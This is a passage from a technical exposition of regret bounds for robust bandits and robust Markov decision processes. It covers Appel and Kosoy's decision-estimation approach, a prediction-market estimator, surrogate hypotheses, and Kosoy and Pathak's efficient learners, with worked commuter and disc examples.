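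In either case, the second part is at most the coefficient times $1+d^2/\varepsilon^2$. The squared distances add up to at most $\beta$, which equals $T\varepsilon^2$, so the second part adds up to at most $2T$ times the coefficient over all rounds. Either limit on the estimates may fail with probability $\delta$, and a failure can make the agent lose at most 1 per round, which gives the last term.

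### Accurate but too hopeful

With ordinary models, an estimate close to the truth also predicts rewards well, so $\alpha$ needs separate treatment only when hypotheses are sets. Appel and Kosoy give the example of an arm whose expected reward is at least 0.7 according to a true hypothesis. The arm actually gives 0.8, but the agent keeps predicting 0.9. This prediction lies inside the hypothesis's set, so its distance from the set is zero and nothing in $\beta$ will correct it.

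Such an error can reduce the agent's reward. Suppose the same hypothesis guarantees 0.85 for a second arm, and the agent predicts exactly that. The agent then prefers the first arm and loses 0.05 per round for as long as it predicts 0.9 for that arm.

Averaging past outcomes is not enough, because nature may change its behaviour. If a hypothesis does not constrain an arm's rewards, the arm may pay 1 for 5,000 rounds and 0 for the next 5,000. A running average is right in the first half, but in the second half it falls only from 1 to 0.5 and overestimates the reward by about 3,470 in total. For changes of this kind, $\alpha$ grows in proportion to $T$.

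### A market that makes the forecasts

Appel and Kosoy control both errors with an estimator that works like a prediction market, in which people bet on events and the prices serve as forecasts. They took the idea from earlier forecasting methods, including work by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues on reasoners who have not worked out everything that follows from their beliefs. The market has one simulated bettor for each hypothesis, a pessimist who bets that rewards will be lower than forecast, and a bettor with a tiny stake who always backs the uniform distribution. The last bettor is included only to prevent division by zero.

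The bettor for hypothesis $M$ bets only if the forecast $\hat\mu$ for the chosen action lies outside $M(a)$. It then backs the nearest distribution $\nu$ in the set, and after outcome $o$ its wealth is multiplied by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\nu(o)}{\hat\mu(o)}}+D_H^2\big(\hat\mu\to M(a)\big).$$

If the forecast gives the bridge a probability of 0.5 and the hypothesis requires at least 0.7, the bettor's wealth grows by about 20% when the commuter is on time and shrinks by about 20% when she is late. The bet is fair at the forecast probability. If the hypothesis is true, she is on time at least 70% of the time, and the bettor gains at least 8% per round on average. When the forecast lies inside the set, $\nu$ equals $\hat\mu$ and the multiplier is 1, so a bettor using a vacuous hypothesis never gains or loses wealth.

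The market sets the forecast for each action by minimising a sum with one term per bettor, weighted by that bettor's wealth. A hypothesis's term is twice the squared distance from the forecast to its set. The pessimist's term is a small multiple of the forecast reward. At the minimum, the bettors' gains and losses cancel whatever the outcome, so total wealth stays at 1.

No bettor can then go on winning for ever. The bettors for the hypotheses share half the initial wealth equally, so each of the $|\mathcal H|$ bettors starts with $1/(2|\mathcal H|)$ and can multiply its wealth by at most $2|\mathcal H|$. The bettor for a true hypothesis tends to profit whenever the forecast is outside its set, and it profits more the further outside the forecast is. Its limited wealth therefore limits the total error. With an allowance for bad luck, Appel and Kosoy obtain

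$$\beta=\ln\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta}.$$

With $\delta=0.01$, this is about 12.2 for a thousand hypotheses and 19.1 for a million. If the coefficient is proportional to $\varepsilon$ and stays the same, the main term in the regret bound grows by only a quarter between the two. Treating the best action under each hypothesis as a separate arm would instead multiply the bound by about 32. But the coefficient also grows if each new hypothesis has its own best action, about which the other hypotheses give no information, and the advantage over trial and error may then disappear.

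The pessimist starts with nearly half the wealth, so it can at most about double its money. This restricts how often the market can forecast too much reward, and gives

$$\alpha=\sqrt T\Big(2\sqrt{\ln2}+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\Big).$$

Over 10,000 rounds with $\delta=0.01$, the limit is about 470, compared with the 3,470 that the running average reached in the example.

With these values, two hypotheses, 10,000 rounds and $\delta=0.01$, the regret bound for the choice between acting and waiting is about 1,350. The main term contributes about 680, optimism 470 and the failure term 200. If A is true, the agent can expect at least 0.565 per round, only slightly better than waiting. The simple rule of acting until failures outnumber successes by ten had a regret of at most 5 in the same task. A general theory can't use the features that make one small problem easy, and its bounds are most useful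 for problems where nobody knows a good rule.

### Infinite classes and fattened hypotheses

A market with one bettor per hypothesis works only for a finite class. For an infinite class, one can choose finitely many hypotheses so that every hypothesis in the class is close to one of them. The covering number $\mathcal N(\mathcal H,\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number needed so that every hypothesis in the class is within Hellinger distance $\varepsilon$ of a chosen one for every action. This distance is measured from each set to the other, so two hypotheses are close only if their sets nearly coincide.

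But a selected hypothesis that is close to a true one may be false. Suppose the bridge is on time with probability 0.7 and the nearest selected hypothesis fixes it at 0.704. Over a long enough task, its bettor could lose money on this difference. Appel and Kosoy therefore "fatten" each selected hypothesis by adding every distribution within $\varepsilon$ of its sets. The fattened version contains the true hypothesis's sets, so it is also true, and its bettor has the same protection as before. The ordinary theory has no such step because it cannot express a model with a margin around it.

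The resulting bound on the estimation error is

$$\beta=\min_{\varepsilon>0}\Big(2\ln\frac{2\,\mathcal N(\mathcal H,\varepsilon)}{\delta}+8T\varepsilon^2\Big).$$

A finer selection needs more bettors, while a coarser one leaves a larger error in every round. For the class of all fixed probabilities between 0 and 1, the best $\varepsilon$ over 10,000 rounds is about 0.0035. Roughly 160 hypotheses are enough at that value, and the fattened version of "exactly 0.7" allows anything from about 0.695 to 0.705. At $\delta=0.01$, $\beta$ is about 22, so an infinite class with one unknown parameter is only slightly harder to estimate than a finite class of a million hypotheses.

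With $k$ unknowns, the covering number typically grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^k$, and $\beta$ is of order $k\ln T$. Only the estimator uses the fattened sets. The agent still measures its regret against the original, narrower sets, so the fattening does not lower the guarantee it has to match.

### What the coefficient decides

If the coefficient of a class shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of $\varepsilon$, and some estimator keeps both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ below $T^q$ for some $q<1$, then E2D learns the class in the uniform sense defined earlier, with regret of order $T^p$ for some $p<1$. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of $\varepsilon$, no algorithm can achieve such a regret bound.

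An example of the second kind is a coefficient that shrinks like $1/\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. E2D could still bring average regret to zero, but only at the rate $1/\ln T$. To halve its average regret, the agent would have to square the number of rounds, for example from a thousand to a million.

The half-space hypotheses from the discussion of "at least" and "exactly" come close to this. In $D$ dimensions, an estimate under which every arm pays exactly $1-g$ conflicts with such a hypothesis only on a small patch of arms, whose share of the sphere is of order $g^{(D-1)/2}$. However the agent distributes its actions, some patch gets no more than this share. The hypothesis at its centre stays within the budget if the share is at most $\varepsilon^2$, so the coefficient is at least of order

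$$g=\varepsilon^{4/(D-1)}.$$

At $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt T$, multiplying this lower limit on the coefficient by $T$ gives $T^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$, the same rate as in Kosoy's lower bound. In 21 dimensions the limit is $\varepsilon^{0.2}$, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds. If a class included half-spaces of every dimension, its coefficient would shrink more slowly than any positive power of $\varepsilon$.

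The coefficient is less informative about how fast an agent can learn. The table compares the bounds for sets with those Foster and colleagues proved for ordinary models whose coefficient shrinks at the same rate. It leaves out logarithmic factors and estimation error.

| Coefficient shrinks like | Upper bound for E2D | Lower bound for sets | Lower bound for ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | $T^{1/2}$ | none | $T^{1/2}$ |
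| $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |
| $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ | $T^{5/6}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{5/6}$ |

In the middle row, the upper and lower bounds for a million rounds are about 32,000 and 1,000, or 0.03 and 0.001 per round. The true figure may be anywhere between them.

Both lower bounds rely on environments that the learner can't distinguish, but they require different degrees of similarity. The ordinary proof only requires that the learner confuse two models with some constant probability, say one in four, and lose a lot whenever it does. That allows a radius of about $1/\sqrt T$. In Appel and Kosoy's proof, nature imitates the estimate as closely as the true hypothesis permits, and the difference this makes to the learner's behaviour has to be smaller than the regret to be proved. When the coefficient shrinks like $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, the radius therefore has to shrink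 to about $1/T$, which makes the coefficient only $T^{-1/2}$, where the upper bound has $T^{-1/4}$.

### The linear case with a smaller dimension factor

For linear robust bandits, the class that Kosoy's IUCB algorithm handles, Appel and Kosoy bound the coefficient by

$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)\le16\Big(\frac1S+1\Big)R\sqrt{D_W D_Z}\;\varepsilon\ln\frac1\varepsilon.$$

The proof lets the adversary reveal its weights first, which by a minimax theorem does not change the value of the game. The agent can then draw a hypothesis according to those weights and play that hypothesis's best action. The agent loses relative to a hypothesis $M$ only if, for $M$'s best action, the estimate predicts less than $M$ guarantees. In that case the estimate violates $M$'s equations at that action.

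The adversary would like the estimate to violate each hypothesis at that hypothesis's own best action but satisfy it at the best actions of the others, since the agent would then learn little about it from playing those other actions. A linear class limits this because the size of a violation depends linearly on the hypothesis vector, which has $D_Z$ coordinates. The average squared violation at a hypothesis's own best action is therefore at most $D_Z$ times the violation that the agent can expect to detect, so the coefficient grows only with the square root of $D_Z$.

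The estimation error $\beta$ of a linear class is of order $D_Z\ln T$, so the radius $\sqrt{\beta/T}$ contributes another factor of $\sqrt{D_Z}$ to E2D's bound. This gives the improved regret bound stated earlier, with $D_Z$ where IUCB's bound has $D_Z^2$. If $S$, $R$ and $D_W$ stay the same, doubling $D_Z$ doubles the bound instead of quadrupling it. The bound does not depend on the number of actions or outcomes, provided both are finite.

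However, the constants are large. In the example of the doctor and the medicines, the coefficient is at most about $2{,}700\,\varepsilon\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. With the constants and logarithms included, the bound on average regret takes more than two trillion months to fall below 1, compared with 290,000 months without them.

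## From single choices to sequences of states

Each round of a robust bandit starts over, but most tasks take several steps. Each action changes the situation in which the agent makes its next choice. A sequence of steps can be treated as one round, but then every plan for the sequence is a separate arm, and the number of arms becomes very large.

### Robust Markov decision processes

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the current state and the agent's action fix the probabilities of the reward and the next state, but in a robust one they fix only a credal set. Appel and Kosoy study the episodic version, which restarts every $H$ steps and has $S$ possible states and $A$ actions at each step. A hypothesis assigns a credal set $\mathbb M(h,s,a)$ over rewards and next states to each step $h$, state $s$ and action $a$. These sets can differ greatly in width. In one of their examples, a household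 robot's movements and the objects it handles follow roughly fixed probabilities, so those sets can be very narrow, but people's reactions are harder to predict and need wider sets.

As before, an episode becomes one round of a robust bandit if the "action" is a whole policy $\pi$ and the "outcome" is the trajectory, the full list of states, actions and rewards. Nature follows some rule $\sigma$ within the episode, which picks a distribution from $\mathbb M(h,s,a)$ at each step and may depend on everything that has happened so far. If $\sigma\bowtie\pi$ is the resulting distribution over trajectories, the hypothesis for the bandit is

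$$M(\pi)=\{\sigma\bowtie\pi:\ \sigma\text{ always picks from }\mathbb M\}.$$

The earlier definition of regret then applies unchanged, with $T$ as the number of episodes. Nature may switch to a different rule in every episode.

Suppose the commuter's trip has two steps. She crosses the river by bridge or tunnel, which leaves her ahead of or behind schedule, and then takes a bus or a taxi. She earns 1 if she gets to work on time.

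| Situation | Action | What the hypothesis allows | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Bus | On time with probability 0.9 to 1 | 0.9 |
| Ahead | Taxi | On time with probability 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Behind | Bus | On time with probability 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Behind | Taxi | On time with probability 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Home | Bridge | Ahead with probability 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.70 |
| Home | Tunnel | Ahead with probability 0.4 to 1 | 0.66 |

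The last two values depend on the first four. In the worst case, the bridge leaves her ahead half the time, and she then has a guarantee of 0.9 if she is ahead and 0.5 if she is behind, which averages 0.7. Since the hypothesis constrains each step separately, she can always work backwards like this:

$$V_h(s)=\max_a\min_{\mu\in\mathbb M(h,s,a)}\mathbb E_{(r,s')\sim\mu}\big[r+V_{h+1}(s')\big],\qquad V_{H+1}=0.$$

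In *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, Gelb calls these processes crisp supra-MDPs and gives an algorithm for finding the best policy over a fixed number of steps. With an infinite horizon and discounted rewards, at least one best policy is stationary, meaning it uses the same rule at every step.

The commuter has only eight policies that pick a definite action in each situation. With ten steps, five states and four actions, there are $4^{50}$ such policies, or about $10^{30}$. An adversarial bandit algorithm that treated each policy as a separate arm would need more than $10^{30}$ episodes.

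### A game in which nature moves second

A robust Markov decision process is equivalent to a zero-sum stochastic game, a game that moves between states and in which one player's gain is the other's loss. One player picks an action, and the other sees it and then picks a distribution from the credal set for that action.

The player's guarantee depends on this order. In the earlier matching game, a hidden coin toss guarantees 1/2 only because both players move at once. If the opponent saw the player's choice first, the guarantee would be 0. In *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, Tian and colleagues let both players move at once and hide the opponent's moves from the learner. Appel and Kosoy describe that setting as a special case of their own, and their general framework does cover it, since a hypothesis can assign any credal set to each policy. But *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov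 Games* points out that Appel and Kosoy's regret bound for processes with finitely many states does not carry over, because it compares the learner with the lower, turn-based value.

One could try to close the gap by treating each mixture, such as "toss a coin with bias 0.3", as a separate action. With two original actions and mixtures spaced $\varepsilon$ apart, there are about $1/\varepsilon$ actions. A bound proportional to $\sqrt{AT}$ becomes $\sqrt{T/\varepsilon}$, and the spacing between mixtures adds a loss of order $\varepsilon T$. The best spacing is $T^{-1/3}$, which makes both terms of order $T^{2/3}$. Tian and colleagues already had that rate, and with three or more original actions the result is worse.

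Results for simultaneous-move games do apply to turn-based ones. A turn-based opponent can be treated as making a hidden move that lists a reply to each action the learner might take. There may be a vast number of such lists, but the bounds of Tian and colleagues don't depend on the number of hidden moves. Tian and colleagues do assume that, before each episode, the opponent commits to a rule that depends only on the step and the state, whereas Appel and Kosoy let nature react to anything that happens during the episode.

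### How fast an agent can learn

Tian and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for $T\ge H^3SA$, regret against the guaranteed value of the simultaneous game can be kept to order

$$H^2(SA)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

The algorithm runs a separate adversarial bandit for each step and state. After each action, it credits that action with the reward plus an estimate of the next state's value. The exponent is 2/3 because these estimates are difficult to keep up to date.

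Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-step game. In terms of rewards, a second-step state gives a reward of 1 in the first 990,000 of a million episodes and 0 in the last 10,000. A learner that averages all past rewards still values that state at 0.99 at the end, so its overestimates over the last 10,000 episodes add up to about 9,950. Forgetting old data reduces this error, but the learner must then keep relearning which actions are good. If it remembers about $W$ of $T$ episodes, the loss from slow adaptation is of order $W$ and the loss from relearning is of order $T/\sqrt W$. For a million episodes the two are equal at $W=10{,}000$, where each is about 10,000, or $T^{2/3}$.

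An opponent that rarely changes its policy is easier to learn against. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* gives an algorithm whose regret is at most of order $\sqrt{LT}$ if the opponent changes its policy $L$ times, and the algorithm does not need to know $L$. Ignoring the other factors, four changes in a million episodes give a regret bound of 2,000 instead of 10,000.

For robust Markov decision processes, Appel and Kosoy obtain

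$$\tilde O\big(H\sqrt{S^3AT}\big)$$

however often nature changes its behaviour. This formula uses a different scale of reward. Tian and colleagues let each step pay up to 1, so an episode can pay up to $H$. Appel and Kosoy assume that the process is "1-bounded", which means that nature has some permitted way to behave under which the expected reward still to come never exceeds 1, whatever the agent does. An episode may pay more than that if nature is generous, but no policy can guarantee more. To compare the bounds for episodes that pay at most 1, one must divide the older bound by $H$. The new bound is then smaller when

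$$T>S^7A.$$

With four actions, this takes 312,500 episodes for five states and about five billion for twenty states. Without the adjustment for scale, the threshold would be lower by a factor of $H^6$, which is a million for ten steps.

The bound that Liu and colleagues proved in November 2026, $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AT}$, also needs conversion. Their $S$ counts the states at all steps together, which is $HS$ in the notation used here, and the total reward in each of their episodes can be as high as $H$. The adjustments for these two differences cancel, so the bound is still $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AT}$, with $S$ now the number of states per step. This is smaller than Appel and Kosoy's bound when there are more states than steps. The table gives average regret per episode for ten steps and four actions, without constants and logarithms.

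| States | Episodes | Tian and colleagues | Appel and Kosoy | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 million | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 100 million | 0.058 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| 20 | 1 million | 0.43 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 100 million | 0.093 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 10 billion | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.013 |

Values above 1 guarantee nothing. The 2025 bound is clearly better than the 2020 bound for small problems with very many episodes, but with twenty states it is better only after billions of episodes.

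### Replacing each hypothesis with a weaker one

Appel and Kosoy's bound covers every 1-bounded robust Markov decision process with the given numbers of steps, states and actions. This class is infinite-dimensional because a credal set can have any closed convex shape, and no fixed number of parameters can describe every such shape. The estimator that works like a prediction market needs a class that a manageable number of hypotheses can approximate, so Appel and Kosoy first replace each hypothesis with a much simpler one.

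The simpler hypothesis recommends one action $a_{h,s}$ for each step and state. It allows any outcome at all after the other actions. For the recommended action, it sets only a floor:

$$\mathbb E\big[r+f_{h,s}(s')\big]\ge c_{h,s},$$

where $f_{h,s}$ gives each possible next state a value between 0 and 1 and $c_{h,s}$ is a constant. The distributions that satisfy this inequality form a half-space.

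We build such a surrogate from a hypothesis $\mathbb M$ by recommending the action with the best guaranteed value, setting $f_{h,s}$ to the guaranteed value $V_{h+1}$ of the next state, and setting $c_{h,s}$ to $V_h(s)$. For the commuter this gives three constraints. If she takes the bridge from home, her expected value at the next step is at least 0.7, where being ahead is worth 0.9 and being behind is worth 0.5. She is on time with probability at least 0.9 if she is ahead and takes the bus, and at least 0.5 if she is behind and takes a taxi. The surrogate omits the tunnel and the upper limits in the original hypothesis.

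The surrogate may even allow events that the original hypothesis ruled out. Suppose the original excluded a breakdown on the bridge, which would leave her no chance of being on time. The surrogate allows a breakdown with probability 2/9 if she is ahead of schedule the rest of the time, because her overall chance of being on time is then $\tfrac79\times0.9=0.7$.

Nevertheless, low regret against the surrogate $\mathbb M'$ implies low regret against $\mathbb M$. Every distribution that $\mathbb M$ allows for a recommended action meets the floor, by the definition of $V_h(s)$. The surrogate is therefore true whenever the original is. It also has the same guaranteed value. If the agent follows the recommendations, the expected reward collected so far plus the value of the current state never falls from one step to the next, so the expected total is at least the value at the start. A weaker hypothesis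 cannot guarantee more than the original, so the two guarantees are equal. Regret against $\mathbb M'$ therefore uses the same standard but takes the maximum over a larger set of environments, and

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\mathbb M,T)\le\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\mathbb M',T).$$

The 1-bounded assumption keeps all values between 0 and 1. Whether the agent needs to randomise depends on the order of moves. When nature sees the action, randomising doesn't help the agent, so one recommended action per state is enough. In a simultaneous game, the best guarantee may require a mixture of actions.

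With ten steps and five states, a surrogate needs at most 50 recommendations and 300 numbers. Appel and Kosoy build a special version of the prediction market for these hypotheses. Its estimation error is of order $HS^2\ln T$, plus a term that is usually smaller. They also show that a suitably modified decision-estimation coefficient is at most $2\sqrt{2(HSA+1)}\,\varepsilon$. Putting the two together, without constants and logarithms, gives the regret bound:

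$$T\cdot\sqrt{HSA}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{HS^2}{T}}=H\sqrt{S^3AT}.$$

For ten steps, five states and four actions, this would bring average regret below 1 after 50,000 episodes. With the stated constants for the coefficient, it would take about 28 million episodes, even if the estimation error were only $HS^2\ln T$.

Liu and colleagues reach the rate $\sqrt T$ with a related idea. Their algorithm keeps many tables, each of which predicts the value of every state. A table loses weight when its prediction for a state is higher than the reward plus its prediction for the next state. For each table, the algorithm also learns which actions to take. The tables resemble the floors in a surrogate, but the actions can be mixtures, as a simultaneous game requires.

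### Why these half-spaces are learnable

Half-space hypotheses looked unpromising in the earlier example of a continuum of arms on a sphere, because a disappointing trial ruled out only a small patch of hypotheses. Surrogates have the same weakness, since each one predicts nothing about actions it does not recommend.

They are learnable because the number of actions is finite. With $H$ steps, $S$ states and $A$ actions, a surrogate can be wrong in only $HSA$ places. When the agent takes an action in some state, it can test every floor for that action in that state against the rewards and next states it observes. The unknown numbers in $f_{h,s}$ determine how much each next state counts, not which of infinitely many actions is the good one.

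With a single step and one state, the problem is an ordinary robust bandit with $A$ arms, and the bound reduces to $\sqrt{AT}$. Using the earlier figures for a sphere in 21 dimensions, covering all the patches would take roughly 170 million arms. The bound then guarantees nothing until about round 170 million, which agrees with the lower bound for the sphere. Finite action sets therefore avoid the earlier obstacle only when they are reasonably small.

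Long episodes could have caused a similar problem, since the number of policies grows exponentially with $HS$. The agent avoids this because it can use the trajectory to tell at which step the outcomes fell short. In the proof, the agent adds an exploration bonus to the value of each state, and the bonus is larger for states it expects to visit less often. If it expects to visit a state at a given step with probability $p$, the bonus is at most $2A/(\gamma p)$, where $\gamma$ is the weight on information in the offset coefficient. Each state therefore adds at most $2A/\gamma$ to the expected total at each step, however rarely the agent visits it. Over all $S$ states and $H$ steps, the expected total is at most about $2HSA/\gamma$, which grows only linearly with the number of steps.

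The number of states is a more serious limit. With a million states, ten steps and four actions, the bound gives no guarantee before about $4\times10^{20}$ episodes. This is one reason to merge similar states and accept wider credal sets.

### Known sets around a simulator

Appel and Kosoy's learner knows the states, the actions and the length of an episode, but not the credal sets. Most research on robust Markov decision processes assumes much more knowledge. Typically, an engineer trains an agent in a simulator and worries that the real machine will behave slightly differently. Each credal set is then a ball of all distributions within a given distance of the simulator's. The training data come from the distribution at the centre of the ball, and the goal is a policy that performs well in the worst case over the whole ball.

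If the simulator puts the commuter ahead of schedule with probability 0.6 and the allowed error is 0.1, the worst case is 0.5, and the learner only has to estimate the 0.6. Under Appel and Kosoy's assumptions, the learner doesn't know where the range ends, and nature may keep to 0.8 for thousands of episodes before moving to 0.5. The simulator approach also requires the learner's exact models to include the simulator, and they may not if the simulator is very complex. Appel and Kosoy mention one earlier exception, a 2013 paper by Lim, Xu and Mannor, in which the agent learns while nature is actually choosing from the sets, but each of those sets is either a single distribution or known in advance.

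The word "online" in more recent work can hide this difference. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) studies agents that explore under one set of dynamics and must perform well under others. It defines regret as

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T}\big(V^{*}-V^{\pi_k}\big),$$

where $V^{\pi_k}$ is the worst-case value of the policy in episode $k$ and $V^*$ is the best possible worst-case value. The reward that the agent actually collects does not appear. An agent that follows a fragile policy while nature happens to be kind has high regret by this definition and none by Appel and Kosoy's. The first definition suits an engineer who will deploy the policy later under harsher conditions, and the second suits an agent whose rewards during learning already count.

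The bound in that paper grows like $\sqrt T$, but its coefficient includes a factor for how much more often the worst-case dynamics reach some states than the training dynamics do. If training almost never reaches a state that matters in deployment, the agent cannot learn what to do there. Another factor is about $\beta e^{H/\beta}\sqrt S$, where $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty on worst-case dynamics for departing from the training dynamics. For $H=10$ steps, $\beta e^{H/\beta}$ is about 27 when $\beta=10$ and about 22,000 when $\beta=1$.

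Other papers extend such results to larger problems. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) replaces the number of states with a robust version of the Bellman-eluder dimension, which roughly measures how many separate errors a class of value functions can make before the data correct them. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) considers several agents, each with its own level of uncertainty, and compares each agent's worst-case value with the worst-case value of its best reply to the others.

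In these settings, a number chosen in advance limits how far nature can depart from a reference model. If this number is too small, the real world may lie outside the sets, and if it is too large, every guarantee is lower than it needs to be. Simulator data alone cannot reveal either mistake, because they contain no information about how far the real world departs from the simulator.

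## What can be computed in reasonable time

The regret bounds so far count rounds but leave out the computation an agent must do between them. In the estimator that works like a prediction market, the error grows with the logarithm of the number of bettors, but a computer has to update every bettor in every round. For the doctor who adjusts several medicines, the covering bound that Appel and Kosoy prove allows for about $10^{70}$ bettors if every hypothesis must lie within 0.01 of a selected one. Regret depends on the logarithm of this number, which is only about 160, but no computer could store a list of that many bettors. IUCB keeps no such list, but Kosoy left open the question of when its search over hypotheses, or any other method with low regret, could run efficiently.

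### What counts as efficient

Kosoy and Pathak took up this question in October 2026. They consider a family of problems, each with a written description $\phi$ of length $|\phi|$ that lists the dimensions, the reward coefficients and so on. A learner is efficient if its running time is polynomial in $|\phi|$ and $T$, and if for some fixed $\alpha>0$ its regret satisfies

$$R_T\le \text{poly}(|\phi|)\;T^{1-\alpha}.$$

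Doubling the length of the description multiplies a polynomial running time by a constant, whereas it squares a running time of $2^{|\phi|}$.

If the definition required only that average regret go to zero, a learner could get around the time limit by waiting. Suppose that finding a good arm takes $2^{50}$ steps of calculation. The learner can play arbitrary arms for the first $2^{50}$ rounds (about $10^{15}$) while doing one step per round, and then use the answer. It never computes much in any round, and its average regret eventually goes to zero. The definition excludes this strategy by limiting how fast total regret can grow. If the calculation takes $2^n$ steps, the learner's total regret by round $2^n$ may be proportional to $2^n$, but the definition allows only a polynomial in $n$ times $2^{(1-\alpha)n}$.

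### Balls and linear equations

Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient learner for a special case of the linear robust bandit. The arm $x$ and the outcome $y$ each lie in a Euclidean ball (an interval, a disc, an ordinary ball or a higher-dimensional equivalent). The reward is $a\cdot x+b\cdot y$ with known $a$ and $b$. Each hypothesis consists of linear equations for the expected outcome,

$$Cy+Bx+d=0,$$

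with unknown $B$, $C$ and $d$. A cutoff $S$ on the sine keeps the solutions away from tangency to the outcome ball. The description writes $1/S$ as a row of $1/S$ marks, so a cutoff of 0.001 makes it at least a thousand symbols long and allows the learner correspondingly more time and regret.

This case includes ordinary linear bandits, so no learner can achieve regret better than order $\sqrt T$. It excludes the traffic planner's problem, where the reward is the amount of traffic times a function of the light settings.

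In a small example to illustrate the algorithms, the arm is a number $x$ between −1 and 1, and the outcome is a point in the unit disc. The outcome's horizontal coordinate is the reward. The true hypothesis fixes the expected height at $0.3+0.5x$ but does not fix the expected reward. At $x=1$ the expected height is 0.8, so the lowest possible expected reward, which is the arm's guarantee, is −0.6. At $x=-1$ the expected height is −0.2 and the guarantee is −0.98. The best arm is $x=1$, because it has the highest guarantee.

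### A learner that collects outcomes

IUCB starts with all hypotheses and discards those that fail. Kosoy and Pathak's first learner works from the other end, with a growing record of the outcomes that nature has produced. It joins each arm and outcome into one vector $w=(1,x,y)$ with $q$ coordinates. The true equations are linear in $w$, so the vectors for allowed expected outcomes lie in some flat subspace $\mathcal L$. Without noise, the learner could add one direction to its picture of $\mathcal L$ whenever it saw something new. Averages of noisy outcomes give each direction only approximately, so it keeps an ellipsoid instead,

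$$E_V=\{w:\ w^{\mathsf T}V^{-1}w\le1\},$$

which is long in the directions it has seen and thin in all others. It plays in blocks of $n$ rounds.

1. Start with a small ball of radius $1/\sqrt n$, so $V$ is the identity matrix divided by $n$.
2. For each arm, consider the outcomes $y$ for which $(1,x,y)$ lies in the ellipsoid. If some arm has none, choose that arm. Otherwise choose the arm whose worst such outcome has the highest reward.
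3. Play this arm for $n$ rounds and average the outcomes.
4. If the vector $\bar w$ for this average lies outside the ellipsoid, add $\bar w\bar w^{\mathsf T}$ to $V$, which stretches the ellipsoid to include it. Then return to step 2.

In the disc example, the first four blocks might go as follows, if we ignore noise.

| Block | Arm | Reason for choosing it | Average reward | Average height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
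| 1 | 1 | No outcome on record | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −1 | No outcome on record | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | −1 | Worst outcome on record is 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 1 | Worst outcome on record is 0 | −0.6 | 0.8 |

Each of these averages falls outside the ellipsoid and enlarges it. The learner then stays with arm 1, where nature has already made the reward as low as it can. The learner earned less than −0.6, the best guaranteed value, only in the third block. If nature had kept giving a reward of 0.2 for arm −1, the learner would have stayed with that arm and never found out how bad it could be, but this would not have increased its regret.

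The ellipsoid contains little beyond what nature has already done, so its worst outcome is usually better than the true worst case, which makes the learner optimistic. When that optimism is wrong, the average falls outside the ellipsoid.

The regret bound comes from adding up the regret from two kinds of block. In a block that leaves the ellipsoid unchanged, the learner had allowed for the average outcome. Averages over $n$ rounds are accurate to about $1/\sqrt n$, so the whole ellipsoid stays within about that distance of $\mathcal L$, and the average reward is at most about $1/\sqrt n$ below the best guaranteed value. The regret is therefore at most about $\sqrt n$ per block, and at most about $T/\sqrt n$ over all such blocks, since there are at most $T/n$ of them.

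A block that enlarges the ellipsoid may lose an amount proportional to $n$. But each enlargement multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at least $\sqrt2$, and the volume cannot grow for long because all the vectors have bounded length. The number of enlargements is at most about $q(4+2\log_2 n)$. Up to logarithms and constants, the total regret is

$$n+\frac{T}{\sqrt n}.$$

Longer blocks increase the first term and reduce the second. Both terms equal $T^{2/3}$ when $n=T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds, this gives 100 blocks of 10,000. In the disc example, where $q=4$, the limit on enlargements is then 123, which is more than the number of blocks, so the bound guarantees nothing for a million rounds. In the table, however, four enlargements were enough.

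### Ending a block early

The third block in the table would cost the learner 3,000 over 10,000 rounds, even though a handful of rounds would show that something was wrong. Kosoy and Pathak's second learner ends such a block at once. To do so, it needs a score that says something about outcomes outside the ellipsoid too. It replaces the hard boundary with a penalty $p_V(x,y)=w^{\mathsf T}V^{-1}w$, which is small for familiar outcomes and large for unfamiliar ones, and chooses the arm that maximises

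$$U(x)=\min_{y\in D}\big[\,r(x,y)+\lambda\,p_V(x,y)\,\big],$$

where $D$ is the outcome ball. An arm gets a high score if its familiar outcomes are good or if all its outcomes are unfamiliar, so the same formula covers both earning and exploring.

The learner starts with the identity matrix for $V$ and updates the average outcome $\bar y$ after every round. It ends the block after $n$ rounds, as soon as

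$$n\,p_V(x,\bar y)\ge1,$$

and adds $n\bar w\bar w^{\mathsf T}$ to $V$. An average that reaches a distance of 0.5 into a direction nature has never used ends the block after about four rounds, and a distance of 0.1 takes about 100.

With high probability, the reward at any outcome $y$ falls short of the guaranteed value of the arm by at most $c\sqrt{p_V}$, where $c$ depends on the dimensions, the cutoff and the logarithm of $T$. For any $\lambda>0$,

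$$c\sqrt{p_V}\;\le\;\lambda p_V+\frac{c^2}{4\lambda},$$

so no arm's score is more than $c^2/4\lambda$ below its guaranteed value. The highest score is then at least $V^*-c^2/4\lambda$, where $V^*$ is the best guaranteed value. Since the score is a minimum over outcomes, it follows that for the chosen arm and every outcome,

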